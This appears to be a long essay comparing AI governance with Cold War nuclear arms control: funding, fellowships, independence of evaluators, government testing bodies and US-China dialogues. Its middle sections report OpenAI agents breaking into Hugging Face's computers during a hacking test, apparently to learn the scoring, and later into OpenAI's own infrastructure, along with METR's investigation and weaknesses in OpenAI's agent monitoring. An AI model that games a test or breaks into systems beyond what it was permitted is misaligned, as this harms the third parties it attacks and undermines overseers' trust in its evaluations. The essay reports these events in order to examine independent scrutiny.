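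### How long the money lasts

AI grants run about as long as the old ones did. Ford's first grant to Cornell ran for five years, and MacArthur's university grants usually ran for three. CSET's founding grant ran for five years, and Epoch AI recently received $68 million for three. Coefficient works as quickly as Bundy did. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for a new institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. But Ford followed its first grants to Harvard and Cornell with endowments, while CSET has received more grants but no endowment.

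Open Philanthropy puts its August 2021 grant to CSET at $38.92 million over three years, and The Hoya's *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025* gives a slightly higher figure. CSET's *Funding Policy* lists Open Philanthropy as the only donor above $10 million and six donors between $1 million and $10 million, including the Hewlett and Musk foundations. The list has no dates, so it does not show who has funded CSET since the end of 2025.

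The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* lists a 12-month grant of $275,000, dated October 2024. At the rate of the 2021 grant, CSET would have spent that in about eight days. CSET's decline from 63 staff to 49 is consistent with a smaller budget but does not prove that its budget shrank.

Much more money may be coming. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that planned share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in philanthropic assets (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). If the owners gave away a tenth each year, that would be $37 billion, only part of it for AI safety. TNW points out that independent scrutiny of AI would then depend on AI companies' share prices. The Nuclear Threat Initiative similarly depended on AOL's share price in 2001, but other nuclear funders did not depend on the value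 of the weapons they studied.

### Careers in AI governance

Most programs that bring people into AI governance are short. The Centre for the Governance of AI takes fellows for about three months, and the ERA program in Cambridge, England, is similarly brief. TechCongress sends technologists to work in Congress for about a year. Horizon places people in government offices and think tanks for up to two years. *2026 AI Policy Fellows* introduces the latest group at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. One fellow, who had led a computing team in a European research consortium and worked on projects from cancer to financial crime, is making much the same move as Stanford's particle theorist did. Another works on national security policy at Britain's AI Security Institute.

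The largest such program is probably MATS, which began as a students' side project and trains people mainly for AI safety research. It received its first $250,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2019 and started with five fellows. It now takes around 100 at a time, several times a year, and reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. But MATS admits only 4 to 7 percent of applicants, and many people that good would probably have found a job in the field anyway.

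The University of California's postdoctoral fellowship in technology and international security is closer to the old model. Brennan (2025), in *IGCC Postdoc Dominic Brennan Talks Nuclear Reactors, Algorithms, and Emissions*, says that four new fellows started in Washington that September, in the program's fifth year. Brennan came to policy from the hard sciences. At four fellows a year, the program is much smaller than MATS, and the fellowship is still a temporary job.

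No funder of AI governance appears to have tried anything like MacArthur's 2003 plan, which involved universities promising to keep tenured posts. Coefficient's call invited proposals for research projects, training programs, general support for organizations and "other projects." It did not mention professorships, though a separate program helps individuals pay for graduate school. CSET's researchers work at a university, but their jobs depend on further grants.

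But counting professorships with "AI governance" in the title would miss some of the people who do the work. Many of Reuel's coauthors on the catalog of open problems are computer scientists, and they published it in a machine learning journal. A young computer scientist can therefore do technical AI governance and still impress an ordinary computer science department, especially by working on problems such as testing models or tracing their training data. An estimate of how many chips a smuggler could hide is less likely to win anyone tenure there. Physicists who studied missile defense had a harder time, because their departments didn't regard the work as physics.

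### From nuclear policy to AI

A few experienced people have come from the older field. Chris McGuire, the arms control expert who now works on chips, also served on the staff of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and at the White House. He told ChinaTalk that in mid-2021 he suggested that the United States say publicly that it would not let AI decide to use nuclear weapons, and that Defense Department officials found the idea strange. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the government promised to keep a human involved in every such decision.

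Pranay Vaddi, who ran arms control policy at the National Security Council, now works at Sandia, one of the nuclear weapons laboratories, and at MIT. He said on the same podcast that he and many others in nuclear policy who have turned to AI can't match McGuire in a discussion of what AI can do for nuclear work.

A two-year grant made in December 2025 funds the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator, which teaches AI to 25 to 30 mid-career nuclear specialists a year, according to Carnegie Corporation's *Institute for Security and Technology, Inc*. Participants attend an intensive course in the San Francisco Bay Area and write research projects with mentors from both fields. The stated reason for the grant is that most nuclear experts in civil society and universities don't know enough about AI.

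The Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026) names the program's first 26 participants, chosen from more than 100 applicants. Fourteen work for the American armed forces or government departments, and four for weapons laboratories or a weapons plant. Only four come from civil society or a civilian university. Many of the participants will presumably return to their old jobs knowing more about AI, which is useful for nuclear policy but adds few people to AI governance. Applications for the second group close on January 8, 2027.

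### Whether a fast field needs permanent posts

Coefficient's leaders think AI could transform the world within a few years. If they are right, a doctoral student who starts now may finish too late to help, and money is worth more to an organization today than in two years. A short fellowship can have someone working on current models within weeks. It also limits how much a funder can lose on a mistake, because the funder can decline to renew an outdated project, while a university may have to pay a professor for thirty years.

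Staff turnover can even be the purpose of a program. Some of the best evidence of CSET's influence is that its researchers left for jobs in government.

The nuclear experience suggests that a field can survive this way only while somebody keeps funding it. Reppy and von Hippel described the effects of a dozen years with almost no faculty hiring. After the attacks of September 2001, the government suddenly worried about unsecured nuclear material and biological weapons, but it had few independent scientists to consult. The MacArthur Foundation could create fellowships in a few months, but it could not quickly produce the senior people needed to supervise the fellows.

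AI governance may already have a mild version of this problem. Coefficient has more money than its staff can give away, and in May 2026 it extended an application deadline because too few people had applied. Muehlhauser says his team often hires people straight from university, but can take only so many before it needs more experienced managers. A fellowship program that trains a hundred beginners in a summer can't supply people with ten years' experience. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that governments' AI safety institutes have struggled to keep their staff.

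The worry that professors would fall behind is also a bit exaggerated, because tenure isn't tied to a topic. Von Hippel went from arguing about missile defense to measuring the radiation from a warhead on a Soviet ship. A professor who studied compute thresholds in 2023 could have moved on to hardware verification by 2026 without a foundation's permission. Permanent posts would be a poor bet only if AI governance stopped mattering or if AI systems took over the research, a possibility some people at Coefficient would take seriously.

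However, Cornell broke its promise to supplement the endowment, and many of MacArthur's university grants paid for jobs that already existed. The money Ford had already handed over was safer, because the university could not so easily stop paying out the income. A funder who wanted permanent posts in AI governance would therefore do better to endow them fully than to rely on a university's promise.

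At a payout of 5 percent, a $5 million endowment yields $250,000 a year, enough for a professor's salary and a little research. Ten such posts, the number in MacArthur's plan, would cost $50 million, less than Epoch AI's latest three-year grant. Filling the posts might be harder than funding them. According to Berger's letter, some of the people Coefficient tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at an AI company. A university offering $250,000 would have to rely on candidates who valued freedom over higher pay.

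## Independence from the companies, and access to what they know

A researcher who takes a job at an AI company sees a great deal of what the company knows but can publish only what it allows. A professor who turns down the salary is free to criticize the company, but with very little access to that knowledge. People obscure this trade-off when they use the word "independent" loosely.

### Four kinds of independence

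An expert who judges an AI company or a weapons agency can be independent of it in four respects:

1. Money. Nobody with a stake in the finding pays for the work or can cut off its funding.
2. Employment. The expert does not work for the organization under examination and does not hope to work there later.
3. Information. The expert can get the facts without that organization's permission.
4. Judgment. The expert decides what the evidence shows and can publish it, and no interested party can change or block the text.

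The Jason group had access to secret information but not the freedom to discuss it. From 1960 it brought leading American physicists together, mostly in the summer, to advise the Defense Department on secret problems. Parallel Narratives' *Science Against the People*, a hostile account, puts its membership at forty-odd and criticizes them for doing this work while keeping their public standing as professors. Science for the People activists recount that when Murray Gell-Mann, a Nobel laureate and Jason member, came to lecture in Paris in June 1972, French scientists asked about his work for the Pentagon. He replied, "I am not free to answer," and they chased him out. His university job was secure, but he had given up the right to discuss the secrets in exchange for knowing them.

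Bethe, by contrast, argued publicly for arms control even though he was a consultant to the Los Alamos weapons laboratory.

### Cornell's study of the bombing

Cornell's study of the air war in Indochina shows how much academics could find out during the Cold War without access to state secrets.

In March 1971 Raphael Littauer, a Cornell physicist, began asking how much the United States was bombing and where. He found very little systematic data and no sign that anyone was compiling it. Ten faculty members and ten students, most of them from Cornell, then searched the public record and interviewed people. They published their findings that year, followed by a revised edition, Cornell University's *The air war in Indochina* (1972). The revised edition covered the bombing of North and South Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia, as well as its cost, the environmental damage and the constitutional questions.

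In March 1972 a member of Congress asked the president for the tonnage of bombs and the number of flights in each country. A senior Pentagon official replied that these details were too sensitive to discuss outside a closed session of the Armed Services Committee. By then the Cornell group's answer to much the same question was already on sale to the public.

The group did not need the Pentagon's money, jobs or permission. It was not neutral, since opponents of the war ran the project, but instructors at American military academies were still assigning the book in this century, so they probably saw it as more than propaganda. The subject also made outside research easier, because Congress has to pay for the munitions used in a bombing campaign, and the bombs leave craters and witnesses.

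Outsiders could sometimes work out a secret date. In 1985 the Air Force wanted to fire an anti-satellite weapon at a target in space, and the law required the president to notify Congress at least 15 days before. He did so on August 20. The Air Force scheduled the test for September 4, then canceled it, saying that someone had miscounted and only 14 days had passed. By then it was known that the target would be an old satellite, whose orbit was presumably predictable. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists worked out by elimination that the test would take place on September 13, and according to Physics Today he was off by only a few hours.

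### The physicists who refused

In 1985 President Reagan's missile defense program, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), began recruiting university scientists and soon had about three thousand inquiries. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois responded with a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds." In the text reproduced by the American Physical Society, the signers argued that taking part would lend their universities' names to a scientifically dubious program. David Mermin of Cornell told Physics Today that each application for money would signal endorsement to Congress, whatever disclaimer came with it.

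By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. Because people who sign petitions are not a random sample, the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, paid for a telephone poll of 549 randomly chosen physicists. They opposed deploying the system by 62 to 23 percent but favored basic laboratory research on it by 77 to 21 percent. The profession as a whole was therefore less hostile to SDI than the pledge suggests, though still clearly against deploying it.

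Professors could refuse money more easily than staff at industrial and government laboratories, who had little control over who funded their work. For laboratory staff, a pledge to refuse might have amounted to a promise to resign. A dozen scientists circulated a separate letter at these laboratories that contained no such pledge. Professors still ran a risk. Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, told senators that he did not much want to fund anyone "outspoken in his rejection of department aims," even for basic research.

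Engineers were more interested in SDI funding than physicists were. Charles, in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus*, describes a Cornell electrical engineer who saw SDI simply as a way to pay for research on semiconductor crystals. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina, the first director of MIT's program, urged great caution about putting pressure on colleagues, though he had deep doubts about SDI's goals himself.

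The pledge still showed that thousands of qualified people could say no to a government program and stay in their field. Most could because a university paid their salaries. Few of the people who know most about frontier AI are in that position. The rest have to leave if they want to refuse, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and set off a new debate about regulation. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, suggested the resignation was "orchestrated."

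### What the companies hold

AI companies hold the secrets, as the state did in the Cold War, and they also have the best-paid jobs and the largest computers. Outsiders may be limited even more by the lack of a theory like the physics Bethe relied on. Even a model's developer cannot calculate from its size and training whether it will break into another company's computers. Someone has to run the model to find out, and until its release only the company can do that or let others do it.

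In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, apparently to learn how the test was scored. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so nobody outside the company could have tested it beforehand.

### What outsiders can still work out

Outsiders can learn much more about hardware because it leaves physical traces. A site that draws 100 megawatts, well above the size that satellites can reliably detect, might hold 100,000 H100-class chips. At the speeds used earlier for compute accounting, these chips would perform about 4 × 10^19 operations per second and reach 10^26 operations in a month. An analyst with satellite pictures and a power estimate can therefore tell which companies could pass California's threshold within a month, without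 asking them.

Such an estimate could be off by a large factor if the analyst guesses the wrong generation of chip, because newer chips do more computing per watt. It also gives only an upper limit on the size of a training run. But as with Littauer's study, a company that disputes Epoch AI's estimates of who owns the world's chips can't withdraw the data behind them.

This method can't show how a model behaves. A satellite image of the building where OpenAI's agents were running would have looked the same whether or not they were attacking Hugging Face.

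### Six days at OpenAI

Outsiders had to go inside the companies to study what happened. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had already depended to some extent on a company's word. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). METR presumably had limited ways to check those answers.

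After the attack, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the visit in unusual detail.

OpenAI had planned to give the investigators two days, but invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data and noted gaps in it. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI said were unredacted, and talked in some depth with nine of its researchers. They could not run the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

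OpenAI also limited the inquiry to seven questions about events between June 26 and July 13. It excluded a later break-in, in which agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plan for preventing another incident. When an OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain some of what they did, the investigators could not pursue it. Yet METR had earlier called for inquiries into how training gives rise to the motives behind misbehavior, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

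METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by its own estimate, which is more than the Hewlett Foundation's one-year grant to CSET. The investigators needed the models because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, more than three people could have read. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also supplied about 5 percent of the agents in the incident. METR found that the model's assessments of the agents were sometimes too charitable. It found no deliberate deception by the model but could not rule it out.

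The right to publish was also limited. METR could always describe the scope and terms of the work in general, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. OpenAI allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. The two organizations tried to agree on wording that would tell readers where something was missing, and a statement at the front certifies that, apart from the marked places, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The statement is valuable because it tells readers, who can't see what was removed, whether the investigators thought the missing material mattered.

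In a footnote, METR admits that it depends on good relations with AI companies and worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. This concern affected its drafting and redaction decisions, though METR stands by its conclusions. Few organizations would disclose this, and the admission is the best available evidence that relying on companies for information can make an organization's judgment less independent, even when the companies aren't paying it.

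A commenter on the forum LessWrong went too far in arguing that nobody could call *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* independent "in any sense" because OpenAI could edit the report, end the free access and leave METR out of the next investigation. The investigators were not OpenAI employees, took no fee, and published findings that embarrassed the company, including that about 700 agents had joined the attack. But the commenter is right about the information, which OpenAI controlled throughout.

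The same commenter wanted investigators to have the powers of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates American plane crashes. Even that agency relies on help from the aircraft's manufacturer, whose engineers know the machine best, but the agency decides what to investigate and writes the conclusions.

METR's access has since grown. In October 2026 it reported that two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, had spent three weeks with deep access to OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They published several weaknesses in the system, so OpenAI was willing to allow some unwelcome findings to become public, but the researchers still needed its permission to get access.

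### Evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access." The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic committed to this in September without waiting for the other companies.

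His precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank alongside its staff. The main weakness of a voluntary scheme is that a company can usually ask the evaluators it invited to leave, whereas a bank supervisor works for a public authority and has a legal right to the bank's records. Employee-like access could also leave an evaluator in Gell-Mann's position, knowing a great deal but allowed to say little about it, unless the agreement protects the right to publish.

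Several proposals would make access a legal duty. In June 2026 Amodei argued that the government should regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with compulsory technical testing. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published that month would require developers to engage external evaluators and disclose the results. That wording seems to let developers choose their own evaluators, and they have a reason to pick lenient ones. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that includes testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies and limits on the speed of development. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and that a White House accord recommended similar steps to the whole industry.

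Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can already demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. These experts would not need to stay on good terms with the developer.

Companies are entitled to raise security concerns about giving evaluators access. Reuel and colleagues point out that broad access to an AI system may conflict with keeping it secure, and every evaluator with an employee's permissions is one more person from whom a spy could steal a model. This risk is a good reason to vet evaluators and control what they copy, but a weaker reason to let the company edit their conclusions.

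Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture," according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, usually to keep out competitors. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks the term is too mild, because companies that originate the regulations don't need to capture them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

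Karpf and Sacks both distrust companies that help write their own rules, but they want nearly opposite things. Sacks attacks the regulation. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, and thinks a few unrestrained companies racing for market share are likely to produce the worst outcomes.

The charge of capture fits some parts of the plan better than others. Compulsory audits cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, so they could protect the leaders, and limits on the speed of development might preserve the companies' current ranking. But evaluators inside a company mainly subject that company to scrutiny, and Anthropic accepted them before its rivals had to, so they seem an unlikely way to burden a competitor. The more serious danger is that evaluators will become too friendly with the people they work beside. A law could reduce this danger by having a public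 body choose the evaluators, pay them and regularly move them between companies.

### Donors with a stake in the companies

Critics have made a similar charge against funders of AI governance. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was funding AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon fellowship, and that it had ties to leading AI companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Critics feared that advisers from this network would shift attention from the harm AI was already doing to distant catastrophes, and would favor licensing rules that only the largest companies could easily meet.

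One reply is that Congress has few technical staff of its own and that an office can ignore a fellow's advice. Both points are true, but an office can only choose from the candidates it is offered, and the funder helps decide who they are. A better reply is that Open Philanthropy was funding work on the risks of advanced AI years before Anthropic existed, so a wish to protect an investment in Anthropic cannot explain why it began that work.

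That refutes the cruder accusation, that concern about catastrophe is a sales pitch. It does less to answer the suspicion that funders, fellows and company founders who have known each other for years share assumptions that none of them will question. The financial ties are also growing, as the OpenAI Foundation becomes a large donor and owners of Anthropic shares may follow. A researcher who concluded that the companies should stop building frontier models would be asking some of these donors to give up much of their wealth.

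A donor can steer research without having a commercial interest in it. In 2015 Judith Reppy of Cornell and a colleague asked the MacArthur Foundation, which made no money from nuclear weapons, to help continue their project on abolishing them. The foundation's staff told the researchers to study stability with small numbers of weapons instead.

Cornell's program later turned down money from the Koch foundations, whose founders made their fortune largely in oil, partly because the foundations had a reputation for attaching political conditions. Harvard and MIT accepted $3.7 million from them. Steven Miller of the Harvard center argued that if his colleagues refused the money, it would go to less competent or less scrupulous people. An AI policy center could say the same about a donor with Anthropic shares, and it would often be right. But acting on that argument is much safer for a center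 like Harvard's, which has an endowment and can afford to lose the donor, than for a nonprofit that needs another grant next year.

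## Governments that ask for advice, and contact with the rival's scientists

Independent experts are not much use to a government that has no decision to make. During the Cold War, American scientists who worked on arms control could usually name the official who might read their work and the negotiation it might affect. They also knew their Soviet counterparts. AI researchers can talk to many officials, but the United States and China are not yet negotiating any limits on AI that either would have to verify.

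### Officials who needed an answer

President Eisenhower set up the President's Science Advisory Committee in November 1957, weeks after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. Most of its members were university scientists, and its chairman, James Killian of MIT, had direct access to the president. Early in 1958, Bethe led a government panel on whether the United States could detect Soviet nuclear tests. The experts took up the same question in Geneva that summer.

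Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961 to do research, advise the president and prepare negotiations. Franklin Long, who later founded Cornell's program, was one of its first assistant directors. The Jason physicists, who advised the Defense Department, could also affect a treaty. In 1995 a Jason study led by Drell found that the United States did not need small nuclear tests to keep its existing weapons reliable. That August, President Clinton decided to seek a ban on tests of any size.

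Government demand for advice was unsteady. Some members of the science committee opposed President Nixon's missile defense, and one, the physicist Richard Garwin, testified to Congress against a supersonic airliner that Nixon wanted. Nixon abolished the committee in 1973, the year the Ford Foundation made its first grants to Harvard, MIT and Cornell. The university programs therefore grew up as the White House stopped seeking advice. They instead advised the arms control agency, congressional staffs and the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress technical advice until Congress closed it in 1995. The State Department absorbed the arms control agency in 1999.

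### Governments that hire their own testers

Britain, the United States and the European Union each have an official body that needs technical judgments about AI. The staffing and funding figures below are from 2024 and 2025 and may have changed.

| Body | Staff | Money | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million a year | None of its own; it tests models by agreement with companies |
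| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Probably a few dozen | Congress allowed up to $10 million a year | None of its own; it relies on voluntary agreements |
| EU AI Office | More than 125, including lawyers and economists | €46.5 million to start | As part of the European Commission, it can demand documents and access to models, and the Commission can order changes and fine developers |

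On these figures, Britain spends about nine times as much on its institute as Congress allowed for CAISI, although CAISI can also draw on its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Britain has the largest group of testers but no law on frontier models for them to enforce. The EU does have such a law, so its officials must make decisions on a schedule, as arms negotiators did.

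The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers. If the panel thinks a model poses a systemic risk, it can send the AI Office a formal alert, which gives the Commission grounds to investigate. The panel is the closest equivalent in AI governance to Eisenhower's committee. It has one advantage over that committee, because Killian's colleagues had no legal way to raise a question with a president who did not want to hear it.

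During the Cold War, most of the government's weapons experts worked for organizations with a stake in the weapons. The AI Security Institute does not build or sell frontier models, so ministers can get in-house expertise without that conflict. Its staff can also test models before release and see secret intelligence about threats, which few professors can do. Jade Leung, who helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI and then worked at OpenAI, became the institute's chief technology officer and later also the prime minister's AI adviser.

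Governments with such an institute probably no longer need an outside center for routine tests before a model's release, but they still need outsiders who can contradict them. Britain changed "Safety" to "Security" in its institute's name in February 2025, and the Trump administration dropped "Safety" from the American one that June. Neither change made the tests worse, but in both cases politicians redefined the institute's purpose, and they could do so again. When Nixon abolished his science committee, its members kept their university jobs and went on criticizing missile defense. A government tester who loses a post for giving unwelcome advice would need a similar place to work outside government.

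Testers also know only part of what a government has to find out. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists meeting observed that policymakers often don't understand current models well enough to write precise rules, while AI developers often don't understand how nuclear commanders make decisions in a crisis. Several called this a translation problem. Hiring more people who can test models would help only with the first of these gaps in knowledge. One option from the meeting was a regular channel between government, AI developers, the national laboratories, military operators and outside experts.

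The AI Security Institute seems to agree that it needs outsiders. In July 2025 it launched a fund of more than £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as intended, and much of the money will go to universities and nonprofits. The institute is starting to fund outside work as well as use it, which helps the field but gives researchers a reason not to annoy it.

### Meetings with Soviet scientists

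Twenty-two scientists from ten countries met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in July 1957 to discuss the danger of nuclear war. They included Americans, Soviets and one Chinese physicist. Doty attended, as did Ruth Adams, who later ran the MacArthur Foundation's security program. The meeting was the first of the Pugwash Conferences.

Participants officially spoke only for themselves, but Soviet scientists needed permission to attend and reported to their government when they got home. This made them less candid but also worth persuading, because an argument that convinced a senior member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had some chance of reaching the Kremlin.

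One Pugwash idea reached the test-ban negotiations. In 1962 American and Soviet scientists jointly proposed sealed automatic seismographs, or "black boxes," that could record earthquakes and explosions on Soviet territory without foreign staff. Khrushchev offered to accept three that December. The American government wanted more, and the two sides also disagreed on the number of on-site inspections, so the proposal narrowed the disagreement but did not end it.

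Doty wanted smaller meetings where the same people could return to one subject for years, so he organized the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group. The Ford Foundation paid for some of its meetings. While working for President Kennedy, Bundy had opposed informal contacts of this kind when the physicist Leo Szilard suggested them, but he was willing to fund them when better-connected scientists were in charge.

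Missile defense was the group's most important subject. At a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann had argued that defenses would make the arms race worse, because each side would build more missiles to get through. Many Soviet participants found it strange to object to a purely defensive weapon. American scientists kept making the argument in both settings, and in 1972 the two governments signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defenses. Soviet leaders also had to consider the cost of their own system and American progress, so nobody can say how much the scientists contributed. The scientists did at least make sure that Soviet experts heard the argument years before negotiations began.

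### Two explosions in 1988

The clearest technical success of Cold War contact between American and Soviet scientists concerned the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which both governments had already signed. The treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The United States had not ratified it, and American officials suspected that the Soviet Union had exceeded the limit several times.

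They based this suspicion on seismic records, and the conversion from magnitude to yield depends on the rock. Seismologists later used these formulas for the two main test sites, where M is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons:

Nevada: M = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan: M = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

A legal 150-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk gives a seismic magnitude of about 6.08. The Nevada formula would convert that magnitude to about 470 kilotons, which would suggest that the Soviet Union had exceeded the treaty limit by a factor of three. The formula overestimates Soviet yields because hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs more of the seismic waves than the colder rock under Kazakhstan. American seismologists had worked out much of this by the 1980s, but they had not independently measured the yield of any Soviet explosion, so officials could dispute the size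 of the correction.

Private American scientists gained access to the area around the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk, before the US government did. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put American seismographs there. Von Hippel helped arrange the Moscow workshop that led to the agreement. The stations showed that the Soviet government would allow this access, which many people in Washington had thought it would never do.

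The two governments held the Joint Verification Experiment two years later. On August 17, 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, and on September 14 American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk. The governments had agreed that each explosion would be between 100 and 150 kilotons. A photograph in Panda and McKeon shows the American and Soviet flags flying side by side on the Nevada tower.

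Each side measured both explosions in two ways. Distant seismographs recorded the magnitude, which was the usual method. For the method the Americans preferred, technicians lowered a cable into a hole a few meters from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and instruments sent electrical pulses down it and timed the echoes to find how much was left. The shock from a larger explosion travels farther before it slows. If one explosion is eight times as powerful as another in the same rock, its shock wave should be twice as far out after twice the time, because both distance and time scale with the cube root of the yield. Physicists could therefore calculate the yield from how fast the cable shortened.

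The results were close enough for both governments to accept the two methods. In June 1990 they signed new verification rules, which allowed each side to use the cable on the other's larger tests. The Senate approved the treaty 98 to 0, and it entered into force that December, 16 years after President Nixon had signed it. The experiment also gave seismologists a well-measured explosion at Semipalatinsk to check their correction against.

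The experiment did not settle whether to ban testing altogether. Many seismologists thought the cable was unnecessary, and the Office of Technology Assessment had found in 1988 that well-calibrated seismographs were sufficient. On that view, the experiment was mainly a way to satisfy officials who did not trust the seismologists. It was still worth doing, because those officials had held up the treaty.

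### Contact between American and Chinese AI experts

The International Dialogues on AI Safety most resemble Pugwash. Since October 2023 they have brought senior Chinese and Western scientists together for a few days at a time, including Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, both winners of the Turing Award. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, organizes the meetings. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In Venice that September, they called for international research on verification.

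At least one Chinese participant, Yao, probably has his government's attention, since President Xi wrote to him in 2024 to praise his work. But the dialogues have mostly produced statements of principle, which nobody can test the way the seismologists tested their formula.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on November 24, 2026, examines in more detail how the two countries could turn general goals for AI into concrete claims that someone can check. Its twelve authors, from China and the West, discuss what they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, three approaches they regard as complementary. They also consider how the two countries could develop verification methods that both would trust.

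Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives a good example of a checkable claim, that a set of chips is running finished models and not training new ones. An inspector could at least try to confirm or refute that claim with some chip-monitoring methods, but nobody would know how to inspect a promise to keep AI under human control. Shih and colleagues say their approaches differ in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more research, testing, and discussion with public authorities and industry.

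Writers in both countries want specialists to meet more often. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues for limited exchanges on how to test models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or deliberately evading human control. Officials could hold some of these exchanges, and unofficial experts could discuss the less sensitive subjects. Carnegie notes that technical research on frontier AI safety is long established in the United States but newer in China, so at first Americans might teach more than they learned. A detailed test for pathogen design could also give someone a list of things to try, which limits what either side should share.

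In Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (2026), Zhang Yue proposes that technical institutions could compare safety tests and share information about accidents, while strict restrictions would remain on military AI, advanced chip design and tools for attacking critical infrastructure. This is a realistic place to start, but it would keep the scientists away from much of what arms controllers worked on, since Doty's group discussed the missiles themselves.

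Panda and McKeon have proposed an expert verification exchange, and they also want more contact between experts in nuclear verification and people who work on AI verification. They admire the technical work but warn that it may run into "an inherently human problem": turning a method into a diplomatic agreement and then into a lasting institution. The Joint Verification Experiment supports their warning, since officials had to agree on sites, yields, instruments and visits before anyone could lower a cable.

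### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The official talks go back to the May 2026 summit in Beijing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing announced the AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement. American and Chinese teams then discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Yicai reports that people described a meeting this year as the first AI dialogue between the two governments, although officials had already held one in Geneva in May 2024.

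On the second day of President Xi's visit to Washington in September, before the two leaders' summit, President Trump said that both countries opposed guardrails for AI. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, meaning the Department of Justice, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). Late the next day, the White House announced that the two governments had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

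*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said both sides would now call AI "super intelligence," the president's preferred term. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, confirms the dialogue and the channel but still calls the subject artificial intelligence. This discrepancy over a supposedly agreed name suggests that the two sides may take a while to define a training run.

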